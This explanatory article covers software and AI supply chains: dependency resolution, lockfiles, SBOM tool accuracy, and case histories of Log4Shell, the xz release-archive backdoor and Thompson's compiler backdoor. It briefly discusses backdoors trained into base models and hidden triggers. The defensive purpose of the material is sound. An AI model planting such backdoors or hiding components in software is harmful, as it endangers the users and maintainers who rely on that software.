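# Knowing what is inside software and AI systems built from reused components

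## How software and AI systems are assembled from existing parts

Most software today consists largely of parts that its makers did not write. A company that sells a program writes some of the code and takes the rest from elsewhere, such as libraries that strangers publish on the internet, operating systems, and services that other firms run. Each separately made part of a system is a **component**. The components, together with the tools and channels that bring them to the user, make up the **software supply chain**. An AI product has a longer chain than an ordinary program because it also uses models and datasets. This makes it hard to determine what the product contains and even harder to predict what it will do.

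People borrow code because it saves them work. Russ Cox, who led the development of the programming language Go for more than a decade, writes in *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019) that a borrowed package spares a programmer from designing, writing, testing, debugging and maintaining that code. He also points out that wide use is a kind of testing, because if thousands of programs rely on a library, other people have probably already run into its bugs and its maintainers have probably fixed them.

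The habit of reusing code spread with the dependency manager, a program that downloads and installs packages automatically. It made reuse so easy that even tiny packages became worth publishing. For example, escape-string-regexp, a package for the JavaScript dependency manager npm, contains a single short function. In January 2019, about 30% of the 750,000 packages on npm relied on it, directly or through other packages. A firm that bought a compiler had grounds to trust it, because the firm knew the seller and usually had some legal or commercial remedy, but a programmer who installs a package from npm often has no idea who wrote it.

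The economic case for reuse is even stronger for models. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that training a model from scratch takes more resources than any other way of producing one, and that only a small number of organisations do it. Everyone else starts from the models those organisations release.

### The parts of a customer-service assistant

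An imaginary retailer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. Its programmers write a few thousand lines of code that receive the question, look up the order, put together a prompt (the text the model will read) and send the reply to the customer.

The programmers call existing code for nearly everything else. A **dependency** is a component that another component needs at run time or during the **build**, the automated steps that turn source code into the program the retailer delivers. The programmers list their dependencies in a file called a manifest. These include a library for web requests, another for the database, and a framework such as LangChain that links model calls and document searches into a sequence. Those libraries have their own dependencies. A **transitive dependency** is a dependency of a dependency, at any depth, and the retailer's programmers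 did not choose it directly.

People who depend on a software package often do not know that it exists. In March 2016, the developer of left-pad, an npm package containing a single eight-line function, deleted it and broke the builds of most people who used Node.js, the system that npm serves. Popular projects such as React depended on left-pad indirectly, and their users found this out when it was deleted, according to Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (2025). Cox describes kubelet, a utility in the Kubernetes system for managing servers, as a fairly small program, but by his count its build runs 3,289 commands and draws on 1,581 packages.

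The build produces an **artifact**, a general term for any file that somebody produces and passes on. Packages, finished programs and saved models are all artifacts.

The retailer downloads a **foundation model** rather than training its own. A foundation model is trained on broad data and reused in many systems. The download includes a **checkpoint**, a saved file of the model's **weights**, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. It also includes a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model can read. The downloaded model is the assistant's **base model** because the retailer will derive a variant from it.

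The retailer derives the variant by **fine-tuning**, which is further training of a base model for a narrower purpose, here on the retailer's past conversations with customers. The retailer could adjust all the weights, but it costs less to leave them unchanged and train an **adapter**, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour. The adapter works only with the exact checkpoint on which the retailer trained it. If the serving software loads it onto another version of the base, the result is undefined.

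The base model may itself be derived from other models. **Distillation** trains one model on the outputs of another, so the new model depends on both its teacher and the collected outputs. Some developers merge models by averaging their weights, and the merged model inherits something from each source. A model's **lineage** is the chain of datasets and parent models from which it descends. The assistant's lineage includes the old customer conversations, the base model, and any data and teacher models used to make the base model. The retailer may never have heard of some of these. Before the model goes into service, it usually undergoes **quantization**, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and time. Quantization can also change the model's answers in borderline cases, but the file often keeps the original model's name.

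None of this training has taught the model the current returns policy, so the assistant looks it up in a retrieval index. To build the index, software splits the retailer's policy documents into passages, and a second model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers. When a customer asks a question, the same embedding model converts it into numbers too, the index finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the retailer's code adds those passages to the prompt. The index works only with the embedding model that produced its numbers. After the main model answers, a filter called a guardrail may block or rewrite the reply before the customer sees it.

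At a lower layer, serving software such as vLLM loads the model's weights and turns its operations into instructions for graphics processors (GPUs). A container image, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs, holds all this together. The container runs on an operating system, typically Linux, with the GPU drivers below that. Even a driver update can affect customers, because if it changes the arithmetic, it can change the model's output.

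A retailer that rents its model over the internet has fewer files to maintain and less to inspect. The provider keeps the weights and can replace them at any time.

### Behaviour that somebody wrote down, and behaviour that nobody did

Cesarano and Monperrus sort the artifacts of an AI system into two kinds. A symbolic artifact specifies behaviour through explicit logic written by a person or a machine. Training scripts, container images, prompt templates and serving configurations are symbolic, and people can find out what they do by reading them or regenerating them from source. A trained artifact encodes behaviour in numbers shaped by data and a partly random training process. The assistant's base checkpoint and adapter are trained artifacts, as are distilled, merged and quantized models. People cannot tell how such a model will behave by inspecting its numbers.

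Suppose the retailer wants to know whether the assistant could ever promise a refund after the deadline. If the retailer's own code contains the rule for granting refunds, a programmer can find it and check it. But if a model generates the promise, there is no such rule to read, and the programmer can only ask the model questions and look at its answers.

The division between symbolic and trained parts is not entirely clean. A prompt template is plain text, but its effect depends on the model that processes it, so reading the template is not enough to know what it will do. A retrieval index contains readable passages, but a trained model produced the numbers that determine which passage is returned. Cesarano and Monperrus also overstate one contrast when they write that the supply chain can verify symbolic artifacts by hash but cannot do the same for trained ones. A hash is a short fingerprint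 computed from a file's contents, and it identifies a checkpoint as well as it identifies a library. As they explain later, the hash does not show how the file was produced. An outsider can in principle repeat the build of an ordinary program and compare the results, whereas two runs of the same training procedure yield different weights.

### How much code lies underneath

The same two researchers, at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, have measured the code that an AI system depends on. They assembled a reference stack of open-source projects that covers everything from collecting data to training and serving a model. For each role in the stack, such as storing vectors or scheduling training runs, they used a large language model to help list candidates and asked it for supporting references. They kept a candidate only if a primary source, such as a system paper or an AI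 laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. They then ensured that every role had at least one project and fixed each of the resulting 48 projects at a released version.

Those 48 projects declare 4,664 dependencies in their manifests and resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and the transitive packages add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. Each line in a chosen project therefore comes with nearly four more that nobody chose, and choosing a project does not mean reading its code. Of the 82.6 million lines in the chosen projects, 51 million belong to the shared layer of containers, build tools and monitoring that all the other layers run on. One compromised component in that layer can reach data collection, training and serving at once.

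The count of code lines leaves out a good deal. For C and C++ components, the researchers took the direct dependencies from the build files and did not trace any further ones. They excluded comments, blank lines, generated files and vendored files, which are copies of other people's code inside a project's own folders. Their dependency graph comes from package managers, so it misses what a program needs only while running, such as the Linux system calls that a container makes or the GPU drivers that load at the start of a job. The count also excludes weights and training data.

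In another respect, the figure of 392 million lines is too large for the assistant, because a retailer that downloads a finished model never runs most of the training software in the stack, and programs rarely execute all of every library they install. The figure describes an AI stack from end to end, and a different set of 48 projects, chosen just as reasonably, would have given a different total. The finding that most of the code is inherited rather than chosen is more reliable. The code missing from the count for the C and C++ projects is nearly all inherited, so a fuller count would probably raise the ratio.

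### Three separate questions

Whoever is responsible for the assistant can ask which parts are present, whether each part matches its description, and what the assembled system does. These three questions require different evidence, though people often treat them as a single question about transparency or trust.

A **software bill of materials (SBOM)** is a machine-readable inventory of the components in a piece of software, and it serves as evidence of which parts are present. It is nested so that each component can have subcomponents. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in other countries publish the official description of an SBOM, most recently in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), and they expect it to include transitive dependencies. An **AI bill of materials (AIBOM)** extends the inventory to models, datasets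 and details of training. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which uses the name "SBOM for AI", asks for each model's lineage and a hash of its weights, among many other details.

Evidence of a part's identity concerns its origin. **Provenance** is the record of where an artifact came from and how it was made. An **attestation** is a signed statement about how an artifact was made or checked. The signature lets the recipient confirm who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not show that the statement is true. According to CISA, an SBOM author's signature likewise assures the recipient that the document is the one the author created, but its accuracy and completeness need separate checks.

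What the assembled system does is the hardest of the three to establish. CISA's *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), issued in January 2025 with the National Security Agency and two other US bodies, calls the skill of establishing it **software understanding**. It defines this as the practice of constructing and assessing software-controlled systems, including AI systems, to verify that they are functional, safe and secure under all conditions, whether normal, abnormal or hostile. The paper argues that manufacturers build software far faster than they can understand it, and that component lists, though useful, do not give enough assurance for critical systems. One of its examples is a flight of twelve F-22 fighters from Hawaii to Japan in 2007. As the aircraft crossed the International Date Line, an unforeseen software condition crashed an on-board computer, and navigation, fuel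 and communication systems failed. It is difficult to see how an inventory of the aircraft's software could have given warning of that. "All conditions" is a very high bar, and the definition sets no level at which a program counts as understood, so it serves better as a goal than as a test that a product could pass.

For the retailer's assistant, answering one question does little to answer the others. A complete list of parts would give the base model's name and version, but the server may hold a different file under that name, because an engineer quantized the checkpoint and kept the label or because an intruder swapped the file. Verifying every file the retailer knows about would still miss the files it does not know about. A container image can hold many of these, because its builders stack one image on top of another and install packages from several sources, and no single manifest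 lists everything in the result.

The retailer's assistant can still give wrong answers when its parts list is complete and every file on it is genuine. If an engineer updates the embedding model and corrects the list but forgets to rebuild the retrieval index, the new model and the old index are both genuine, and the assistant keeps running without raising an error. But the index now returns passages that fit the questions badly, so a customer who asks about returns may get an answer based on the delivery terms.

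Good behaviour, in turn, reveals little about the parts. An assistant that passes every test conversation may still contain an outdated library or a **backdoor**, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition is present. Cox traces the idea of a backdoor to a 1974 US Air Force review of the Multics operating system. The review considered changing a harmless system function so that one very unlikely input would open the machine's protected memory to reading and writing. The function would have worked as before on every other input, so ordinary testing would have had almost no chance of finding the change.

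### Attacks and vulnerabilities

A part can endanger a system through malice or by mistake, and Cox bases his definitions on this difference. In an open-source supply chain attack, someone inserts malicious open-source code into trusted software before it reaches its users, as an attacker did by placing a backdoor in the compression library xz in 2024. In an open-source supply chain vulnerability, attackers can exploit trusted software because an open-source part that its makers took from someone else has a weakness, as with the flaw in the logging library Log4j that came to light in 2021.

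A supply chain attack and a vulnerability can look much alike to the victim. In 2018 researchers found code in the npm package event-stream that stole bitcoin from users of Copay, a mobile wallet app. Someone had written the code for that purpose and disguised it. In 2021 Apple fixed a bug that let a specially made image attachment take over an iPhone without any action by its owner. The bug was in an open-source image decoder that failed to check its input properly, and its programmers had intended no harm. Attackers exploited the bug ingeniously, but they had not put it there, so under Cox's definition it was a vulnerability.

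Cox restricts both terms to open-source components, which suits his article but is too narrow for AI products. For example, he leaves out the 2012 intrusion in which attackers changed constants in the source code of Juniper Networks' VPN software, which let them decrypt its customers' traffic. He agrees that this was a supply chain attack, but excludes it because it did not involve open source. Without this restriction, the distinction between attacks and vulnerabilities also applies to models. Someone who trains a backdoor into a base model and publishes it has attacked everyone who builds on it, while a weakness that the same model picked up from its data by accident is a vulnerability.

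The distinction matters because, as Cox argues, the two problems may have different solutions. A vulnerable library usually does come from its stated source, so proof of origin doesn't expose the flaw. Proof of origin can fail against attacks too. The event-stream attacker asked the original author whether he wanted someone to take over maintaining the package, and the malicious code then stayed in it for two and a half months before anyone noticed. The intent was clear afterwards because the code explicitly targeted Copay. Engineers can't read a model's weights in the same way. If the retailer's assistant misbehaved on some odd phrase, they could find it very hard to tell whether somebody had planted the response or the training data had happened to produce it.

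## Listing the components of a program

To find out which parts its assistant contains, the retailer would probably start with the manifest, where its programmers listed the packages they wanted. The manifest omits transitive dependencies and gives only a range of acceptable versions for most of the packages it names. A dependency manager, more often called a package manager, installs files based on the manifest. The files it installs depend on when, where and how somebody runs it.

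### From a manifest to installed files

Version ranges rely on a numbering convention called semantic versioning. A version number such as 16.13.1 has three parts. Maintainers raise the last part for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature, and the first part for a change that may break programs that use the package. In npm, the requirement ^16.13.1 accepts any version from 16.13.1 up to but not including 17.0.0. Nothing enforces the convention, so anyone who writes a range is trusting the package's maintainers to number future releases correctly.

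The package manager reads the manifest and queries a registry, the public server that holds the packages, for the available versions. Its solver picks a version of each package that fits the allowed range, reads that version's own requirements, and repeats the process until all requirements are met. The result is a **dependency graph**, which maps every direct and transitive package and what each one depends on. The package manager writes the exact versions into a **lockfile**, usually with a hash of each package, then downloads the packages and unpacks their files.

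Suppose the retailer's assistant needs two packages, A and B, which both use a third, C. A works with C from version 1 up to but not including 3, and B needs version 2 or later. On Monday the registry holds C 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1. Only the last two work with both packages, and npm, like Python's pip and Rust's Cargo, usually picks the newest version that fits, so it installs C 2.1. On Tuesday C's maintainers publish version 2.2, and a colleague who then installs the assistant from the same manifest gets C 2.2, along with any new packages it needs. The two computers now hold different programs, even though nobody at the retailer has changed any code.

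A lockfile prevents this. If the programmers saved Monday's lockfile with their code, the colleague's package manager can use it to install C 2.1 again. The colleague also misses any fixes in C 2.2 until somebody updates the lockfile. Only the lockfile of the application at the top of the graph takes effect. If B's maintainers publish one for B, the retailer's package manager normally ignores it and works out B's requirements again.

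Later, C's maintainers publish version 3.0, and B's next release requires it. A still requires a version below 3. If the assistant's manifest allows the older release of B, the solver can go back to that release and keep C 2.2. If the manifest requires the new release, no single version of C meets both packages' requirements. In that case, pip stops with an error, while npm can install C 2.2 for A and C 3.0 for B, so the program contains two versions of C.

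Even popular projects sometimes have requirements that cannot all be met. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tried to generate new lockfiles for 2,105 popular JavaScript projects and 1,361 popular Rust projects. They failed for 55 of the JavaScript projects and 85 of the Rust projects, mainly because maintainers had withdrawn a package or the requirements contradicted each other.

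### Why choosing versions can be hard

The example with three packages is easy to solve. In a graph of several hundred packages, each with dozens of versions that have different requirements, choosing a version of one package can rule out versions of another far away in the graph, and the solver may have to undo a long series of decisions. Cox proved in *Version SAT* (2016), a post on his blog research!rsc, that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed list of versions is easy to check, but a method that always found a working list quickly would also quickly solve a large class of other problems for which computer scientists believe no quick method exists.

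Cox's proof assumes only that a package can require particular versions of other packages, that installing it means installing everything it requires, that its requirements can change from version to version, and that two versions of one package cannot be installed together. The proof uses 3-SAT, a puzzle already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x4 is true". The task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

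Cox translates the puzzle into packages. Each variable becomes a package with a version 0 for false and a version 1 for true, and because the two versions cannot coexist, the variable can have only one value. Each clause becomes a package with three versions, one per alternative. For the clause above, one version requires version 1 of x1, another requires version 0 of x2, and the last requires version 1 of x4. A final package requires all the clause packages. If a package manager installs the final package, at least one alternative in every clause is true, and the installed versions of the variable packages solve the puzzle. If no installation exists, the puzzle has no solution. A solver that was fast on every set of packages would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

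Roberto Di Cosmo and other researchers in the EDOS project had already proved in 2005 that installing packages is NP-complete in two Linux systems, Debian and Red Hat. Their proof used the fact that a requirement in those systems can list alternatives, such as any one of several text editors. Cargo and similar tools for programming languages have simpler requirements, but Cox's proof shows that the problem is no easier for them, because a package whose versions have different requirements offers the same kind of choice. Cox notes that Jaroslav Tulach had found the same proof in 2009.

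A dependency problem can also be translated into a logical formula. The formalization on the Mancoosi project's website has a true-or-false variable for each version of each package, a rule against installing two versions of the same package, and rules for requirements and conflicts. Several package managers pass such a formula to a general-purpose SAT solver. Pubgrub, the algorithm described in Dart's documentation, builds on the same techniques as these solvers. It tries versions that fit the outstanding requirements until it has met them all or reaches one it cannot meet.

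NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and modern solvers can usually handle real package collections. Cox's more practical worry is that a solver may find a combination of versions that has no recorded conflict only because nobody has tried it.

Some designs avoid the hard search. Cox gave Go a rule that *dependency resolution methods* (2026) describes as minimal version selection. Each requirement gives only a minimum, and the tool picks the oldest version that meets all the minimums. In the example, A asks for at least C 1.0 and B for at least C 2.0, so the tool picks C 2.0 on both Monday and Tuesday, without a lockfile. The drawback is that programs don't get a fix made in C 2.2 until someone raises a minimum. Allowing several versions of a package to coexist also removes the difficulty, but it makes the program larger. *Package Managers à la Carte* (2026), a survey of more than thirty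 package managers, agrees that a simple enough design can avoid NP-completeness but finds that the features of real package managers reintroduce it.

### One program, several dependency graphs

For someone who wants a list of parts, it matters more that the search has several correct answers than that it is difficult. *The Surprise of Multiple Dependency Graphs* (Anugerah and Martin-Jones, 2025) gives the example of webpack, a tool that combines JavaScript files. Version 5.94.0 lists 23 other packages in its manifest. Counting every combination of versions that satisfies the direct and transitive requirements, the paper finds about 6.2 × 10<sup>42</sup> possible graphs.

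Almost none of those graphs will exist on any computer, since npm tends to select new versions rather than choosing at random. The figures for daily change are more informative. They come from deps.dev, a Google service that resolves open-source packages and publishes the results, and on which both authors work. On average, 6.22% of npm packages have a different graph from one day to the next. For PyPI, the main Python registry, the average is 4.63%.

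Besides the date, the operating system can change the graph. The machine-learning library TensorFlow has different requirements on Windows and Linux, so a company that develops on one and runs its product on the other can check its development graph and still miss packages its customers use. The JavaScript package managers npm, Yarn and pnpm can each produce a different graph from the same requirements. A new release of a package manager can also change the graph, as happened in 2014 when the maintainers of NuGet, which serves Microsoft's .NET, changed its rule for choosing versions. Other packages in the same application can change it too, because each may narrow the range of versions allowed for a shared dependency.

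Installation options can have an even larger effect. Many manifests separate the packages a program needs to run from development dependencies, such as testing tools, which an installer can leave out. In js-framework-benchmark, one of the projects that Prado and colleagues examined, the lockfile lists 2,249 packages needed to run the program and 4,930 development dependencies. The project's package count could defensibly be given as 2,249 or, with development dependencies included, 7,179.

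The number of components also depends on the unit counted. Cox reports that building the go command, the main tool of the Go language, takes 714 commands and 297 packages, with 3,132 links between the packages. All these packages belong to the Go project, so an inventory of outside components would be empty. The 1,581 packages in Kubernetes' kubelet come from 137 modules, the units in which Go developers publish code. A correct list of its modules would therefore be less than a tenth as long as a correct list of its packages.

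Anugerah and Martin-Jones conclude that an SBOM suits a finished application, whose maker has already chosen the version of every component, but not a library. A library's maintainers cannot know which dependency graph each user will get, so a clean SBOM from them may give false comfort. They therefore recommend examining what a company ships.

### How generators build an inventory

SBOM generators produce the inventory automatically, and they get their information in three main ways. Many read manifests and lockfiles in the source code. This is fast and can give exact versions, but it covers only what the programmers declared. Others inspect finished files, such as a container image or an executable. They check the operating system's database of installed packages, look in the folders where each language keeps its libraries, and search for names and version numbers inside the files. A generator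 can also watch the build and record which files each command reads and writes. This detects libraries that the build copies into the finished program, even if the program file no longer contains their names.

Watching the build requires the cooperation of whoever runs it, which a customer rarely has. *Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) reports that most SBOMs are generated after the build from package metadata and rules of thumb. It recommends moving this work into the build, and points to in-toto, a system for signed records of build steps, and SBOMit, which turns such records into SBOMs. This would close many gaps, but a record that a compiler read a certain source file does not show that a programmer had earlier copied the file from another project.

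### Different tools, different lists

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 popular C/C++, Java and Python projects. For each pair of tools, they matched packages by name, version and a standard identifier, then divided the number of matches by the length of the longer list. If one tool finds 100 packages and another finds 40 of those, their agreement is 40%. Average agreement was 7.84% for C/C++, 12.77% for Java and 10.09% for Python. The highest agreement was 63.90%, between Syft and cdxgen on Java projects.

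These averages include at least one poorly suited tool, ScanCode. In a closer check of 100 Python projects, it listed only the project itself or ScanCode, and no dependencies. Leaving it out raises the averages only to about 10%, 16% and 13%. Part of the remaining disagreement reflects scope, since a list of only direct dependencies will differ greatly from one that also includes indirect dependencies. Whatever the reason for an omission, a customer who receives just one of these lists has much the same problem, because the list does not make clear what its maker left out.

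The researchers repeated the experiment in October 2025, a year after the first run, with newer versions of the tools. Agreement between tools had not improved. On average, a tool's new version matched its earlier version on only about half the packages. A company that upgrades its generator may therefore see hundreds of components appear in its list or vanish from it, even though its software hasn't changed.

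Agreement does not prove accuracy, so Wang and colleagues also compared the tools' output with lists they had made by hand for the 100 Python projects. GitHub's tool, gh-sbom, found the highest share of the packages, 58.5%, but it returned usable output for only 36 of the projects. The tool cdxgen was second with 43%, and Syft found 12%. The projects specified no version for 74.4% of the 660 packages in the handmade lists. Even a perfect tool could not determine these versions from source code, because they depend on the day of installation.

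Prado and colleagues gave the generators they tested much better input. They made a fresh lockfile for each of 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and counted how many of its packages each generator reported. They then deleted the lockfiles and ran the generators again.

| Generator | JavaScript packages reported | Rust packages reported | Result without a lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | JavaScript: nearly complete if it can install the packages itself; Rust: 3.2% |
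| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | Empty list |

The low JavaScript figures for Syft and Trivy are less worrying than they look because the lockfiles include development dependencies, which both tools largely leave out. In js-framework-benchmark, Syft reported all 2,249 packages that the program needs to run and none of the 4,930 others. Some researchers regard development tools in an SBOM as contamination, but Prado and colleagues want them recorded and labelled because attackers have reached products through such tools. The two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, specify how to describe a component but not which components to list.

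Other gaps are errors or inconsistencies. Syft drops development dependencies from npm projects but keeps them in projects that use Yarn or pnpm. Trivy sometimes removes a development tool from the list but keeps one of that tool's dependencies, which then looks like a component the programmers chose. The version of cdxgen in the study skips any lockfile in a folder named "examples". The tools may also give the same package different names. One project uses a modified copy of React's react-dom package under the original name. Syft reports the copy's real name, while the other two tools report react-dom. This difference can change the results when someone later compares the list with a database of known flaws.

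The two experiments suggest that much of the trouble begins before the generator runs. Generators can largely copy out the list correctly when they have a complete lockfile and an agreed scope. Wang and colleagues ran their tools on projects as the developers had left them, and the results were far worse. The experiments also covered different languages, so lockfiles may not explain the whole difference. C and C++ had the lowest agreement, and they also have the least standard packaging for a generator to read.

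### Parts that leave no record

A lockfile records only what passed through the package manager. Programmers also copy other people's source files into their own projects, and cdxgen looks for such copies by searching filenames for a name followed by a version number. It found a copy of jQuery 3.2.1 this way in one project. It also mistook text in source code comments for components, and one of its entries was "for@license". The tool gives such guesses a confidence score of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lockfile. This method misses renamed files and single copied functions.

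Code from an AI coding assistant can be even harder to trace. A generator will list any package that the assistant adds to the manifest. But if the assistant writes out the code instead, that code goes into the application's own files and looks the same as code that a programmer typed. It may closely follow a function in a published library, including a bug. No manifest entry, filename or version number connects the two, so when the library's maintainers fix the bug, nobody tells the application's owner. Comparing the application with a large collection of published code would find close copies, but it would probably miss code that the assistant had reworked, and some generated code has no single original.

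**Static linking** also hides components in compiled programs. The build copies a library's machine code into the program file, so the library is no longer a separate file. Inspectors can look for leftover version numbers or characteristic pieces of code, but developers often remove these clues to save space.

Java developers have a similar practice, called shading, partly to resolve the conflict between A and B over C. They can pack a copy of C into their library's archive, or JAR file, and rename the copy's internal parts so that it does not collide with other copies. This also hides C from tools that read only the declared dependencies. Reddypalle and colleagues found no hidden components in the 1,000 most popular packages on Maven Central, the main registry for Java. They then examined 4,889 packages whose names suggested bundling, about 0.6% of the registry. Most of these hid few or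 none of their dependencies, but 10.6% hid more than nine-tenths of them. The practice therefore appears to be rare but extensive in some packages, although a search by name will miss packages with ordinary names.

The same team found 57 plugins for Jenkins, a build automation program, that bundle a different version of a library from the one they declare. An SBOM could therefore list a safe version while the plugin runs a vulnerable one. Extensions for the VS Code editor often combine all their JavaScript into one compressed file, which removes the boundaries between packages. Fewer than 2% of the extensions in the study used the manifest field for declaring bundled packages.

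Container images accumulate leftover files from many sources. The team used its tool, Darkfiles, to compare the files in container images with those listed in package records. The 5,000 most downloaded images on Docker Hub, a public registry, served as the pool, from which the team examined those based on Debian or Ubuntu. On average, 30% of the files in an image had no package record, and every image had some unrecorded files. These include configuration files, so the 30% is not the share of components missing from an SBOM. When the team kept only files that could influence the running program or that held sensitive material such as keys, about 1% remained. Kawaguchi and colleagues, cited by Reddypalle and colleagues, measured missing components more directly. They found that 51% of more than 3,500 Docker Hub images contained manually installed software, and that prominent SBOM generators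 missed between 30% and 70% of these installations.

Finally, a program can gain components after the generator has finished. At a software company with about 9,000 engineers, Reddypalle and colleagues traced most unrecorded files to the scripts that set up servers, which fetched programs and settings from other machines. Some of those machines had gone offline, so nobody could check where the files had come from. The company already stored SBOMs from its builds, but these could not include files added after the build.

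### Log4Shell

In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, known as Log4Shell, made it urgent for companies around the world to know which parts their programs contained. Log4j is a Java library that records a program's activity, and the record often includes text from outsiders, such as a username or a search query. When the text had a certain format, Log4j would download code from an address in the text and run it. Cox gives the example of the game Minecraft, where an attacker could take control of a server by sending a chat message.

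A corrected version of Log4j could help only those who knew where they had the old one. A text search was enough to find Log4j if a program's own manifest named it. If it was a dependency of a dependency, the owner needed the lockfile, or a full resolution, for the version that was running, because the newest source code might have different dependencies. If another library had packed Log4j into its own archive, a search had to open archives inside archives, and if that library's developers had also renamed Log4j's parts, a search for the usual names would fail. Customers who had bought a product from another firm often had to ask the seller, who had to do the same search.

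According to Cox, most companies needed weeks or months, and some longer, to list their software, find what was affected, and install the fix. The US Federal Trade Commission warned companies that it might take legal action against those that failed to update, and reminded them that the credit bureau Equifax had been held liable after intruders got in through unpatched software.

Tools have improved, but searching a program for a component is still not routine. Reddypalle and colleagues observe that when a flaw in the web framework React exposed many websites to remote attack in December 2025, the industry still had no established automatic way to determine with confidence whether a given program contained an open-source component. Proving that a component is absent is harder than proving that it is present, because an empty search result may mean either that the program lacks the component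 or that the generator found no lockfile.

Anugerah and Martin-Jones report that in 2024, three years after a flaw in Log4j became public, 13% of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions. Fixed versions had long been available. Across open-source packages, 94.9% of vulnerable downloads that year were old versions of packages whose maintainers had since fixed the flaw. Download counts are an unreliable measure of how many copies are in use. An automated build may download the same old version every night, which inflates the count, while a server set up in 2020 and left unchanged since adds nothing to it.

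## Checking that the delivered program matches its source

Suppose the retailer now has a complete and correct list of its assistant's components. One of them is LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in a single format. LiteLLM's developers keep the source code on GitHub, where the retailer's programmers can read it. But reading it doesn't establish what is in the package the assistant runs, which pip downloaded from PyPI.

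Developers keep source code in a repository, which records each change and who made it, and reviewers read the code there. The code then passes through several other places before it reaches the user, and at each of them someone can alter the program without changing the source that the reviewers read.

| Stage | What can change |
|---|---|
| Repository | Someone with access can move a version label, such as v1.2, to different code |
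| Release archive | The maintainer who packs the source for distribution can add or alter files |
| Compiler | The tool that translates source code into machine code can insert instructions of its own |
| Build server | An intruder can swap a source file just before the compiler reads it and put the original back afterwards |
| Registry | Anyone with a valid password or token can upload a package made from other code |
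| Download | A server between the registry and the user can substitute another file |
| User's computer | The package manager can pick another version, or an installation script can fetch more code |

### Hashes and signatures

Substitution during download is the problem engineers have come closest to solving. If the retailer's lockfile contains a package's hash, pip can hash the file it receives and reject it if the hashes differ. A match shows that the file is the one whose hash somebody recorded earlier. Cox explains that this check prevents an attacker from using download servers or proxies to substitute a different file.

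Somebody still has to decide which hash to record, and Go has a public database for this. When a programmer first asks for a package version that the database lacks, its server fetches the code and stores the hash, and every later download by anyone must match it. The first copy may be malicious, because the database guarantees only that everybody gets the same copy. An attacker who later takes over the hosting site still can't alter recorded versions and has to publish a new one.

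A signature adds a link to a person or an organisation. The signer uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. The recipient still has to know whose key it should be. The signature also does not show which source code the signer used or whether the signer was honest.

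### The xz release archive

The attack on xz in 2024 passed both checks. Most Linux systems include the project's library, liblzma. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained xz for years in his spare time. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. During 2022 other accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to bring in another maintainer. Collin gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* identifies a handover of control as the root cause.

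In February and March 2024 Jia Tan published versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Most of the backdoor was in the public repository, disguised as compressed sample files for testing the library. A compression library needs such samples, including damaged ones, and nobody can read them by eye. The files did nothing until a few lines in a build script unpacked the hidden code and added it to the library. Cox points out that those lines were only in the release archive.

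Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the altered script, but also harmless differences. Release archives of C projects usually contain long build scripts that the maintainer's tools generate and the repository lacks. Because people expected the archive and repository to differ, they had little reason to compare them.

The backdoor targeted sshd, the service through which administrators log in to a Linux computer remotely. As its developers wrote it, sshd did not use liblzma. But Debian had modified sshd to work with systemd, the program that manages a Linux system's services, and the modification linked sshd to the library libsystemd, which depended on liblzma. The backdoor therefore ran inside sshd, where it could intercept a login and run an attacker's commands. It did not run inside sshd on systems whose makers had not modified sshd in this way, such as Arch.

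No verification system had flagged the backdoor before Andres Freund, a Postgres developer at Microsoft, found it while running performance tests on a Debian system. He noticed that sshd was using too much processor time on logins that failed immediately. When he timed one, it took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to liblzma and published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most stable Linux releases had adopted the new version.

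The existing checks had still made the attack harder. Debian's packaging system compares hashes, so the attacker could not quietly modify an old copy of xz and had to release a new version. The release signatures also helped afterwards, because they showed which versions Collin had signed and which Jia Tan had signed. But at the time, Jia Tan was entitled to sign releases, and the signatures were valid.

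### A backdoor that no source contains

A patient reader could have found the altered xz script, because it was text in an archive that anyone could download. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how a compiler could contain a backdoor that is harder to find because it appears in no source code.

Programmers usually write a C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to compile the new one. Thompson showed with a harmless example that such a compiler can contain information that is missing from its source. C programmers write \n for the character that starts a new line. Suppose they want to add \v for the vertical tab, which has the character code 11. The existing compiler doesn't recognise \v, so they write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler recognises \v, so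 they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v, which the compiler will translate to 11. The source no longer contains the number, but every compiler they build from then on will, because each one gets it from the compiler used to build it.

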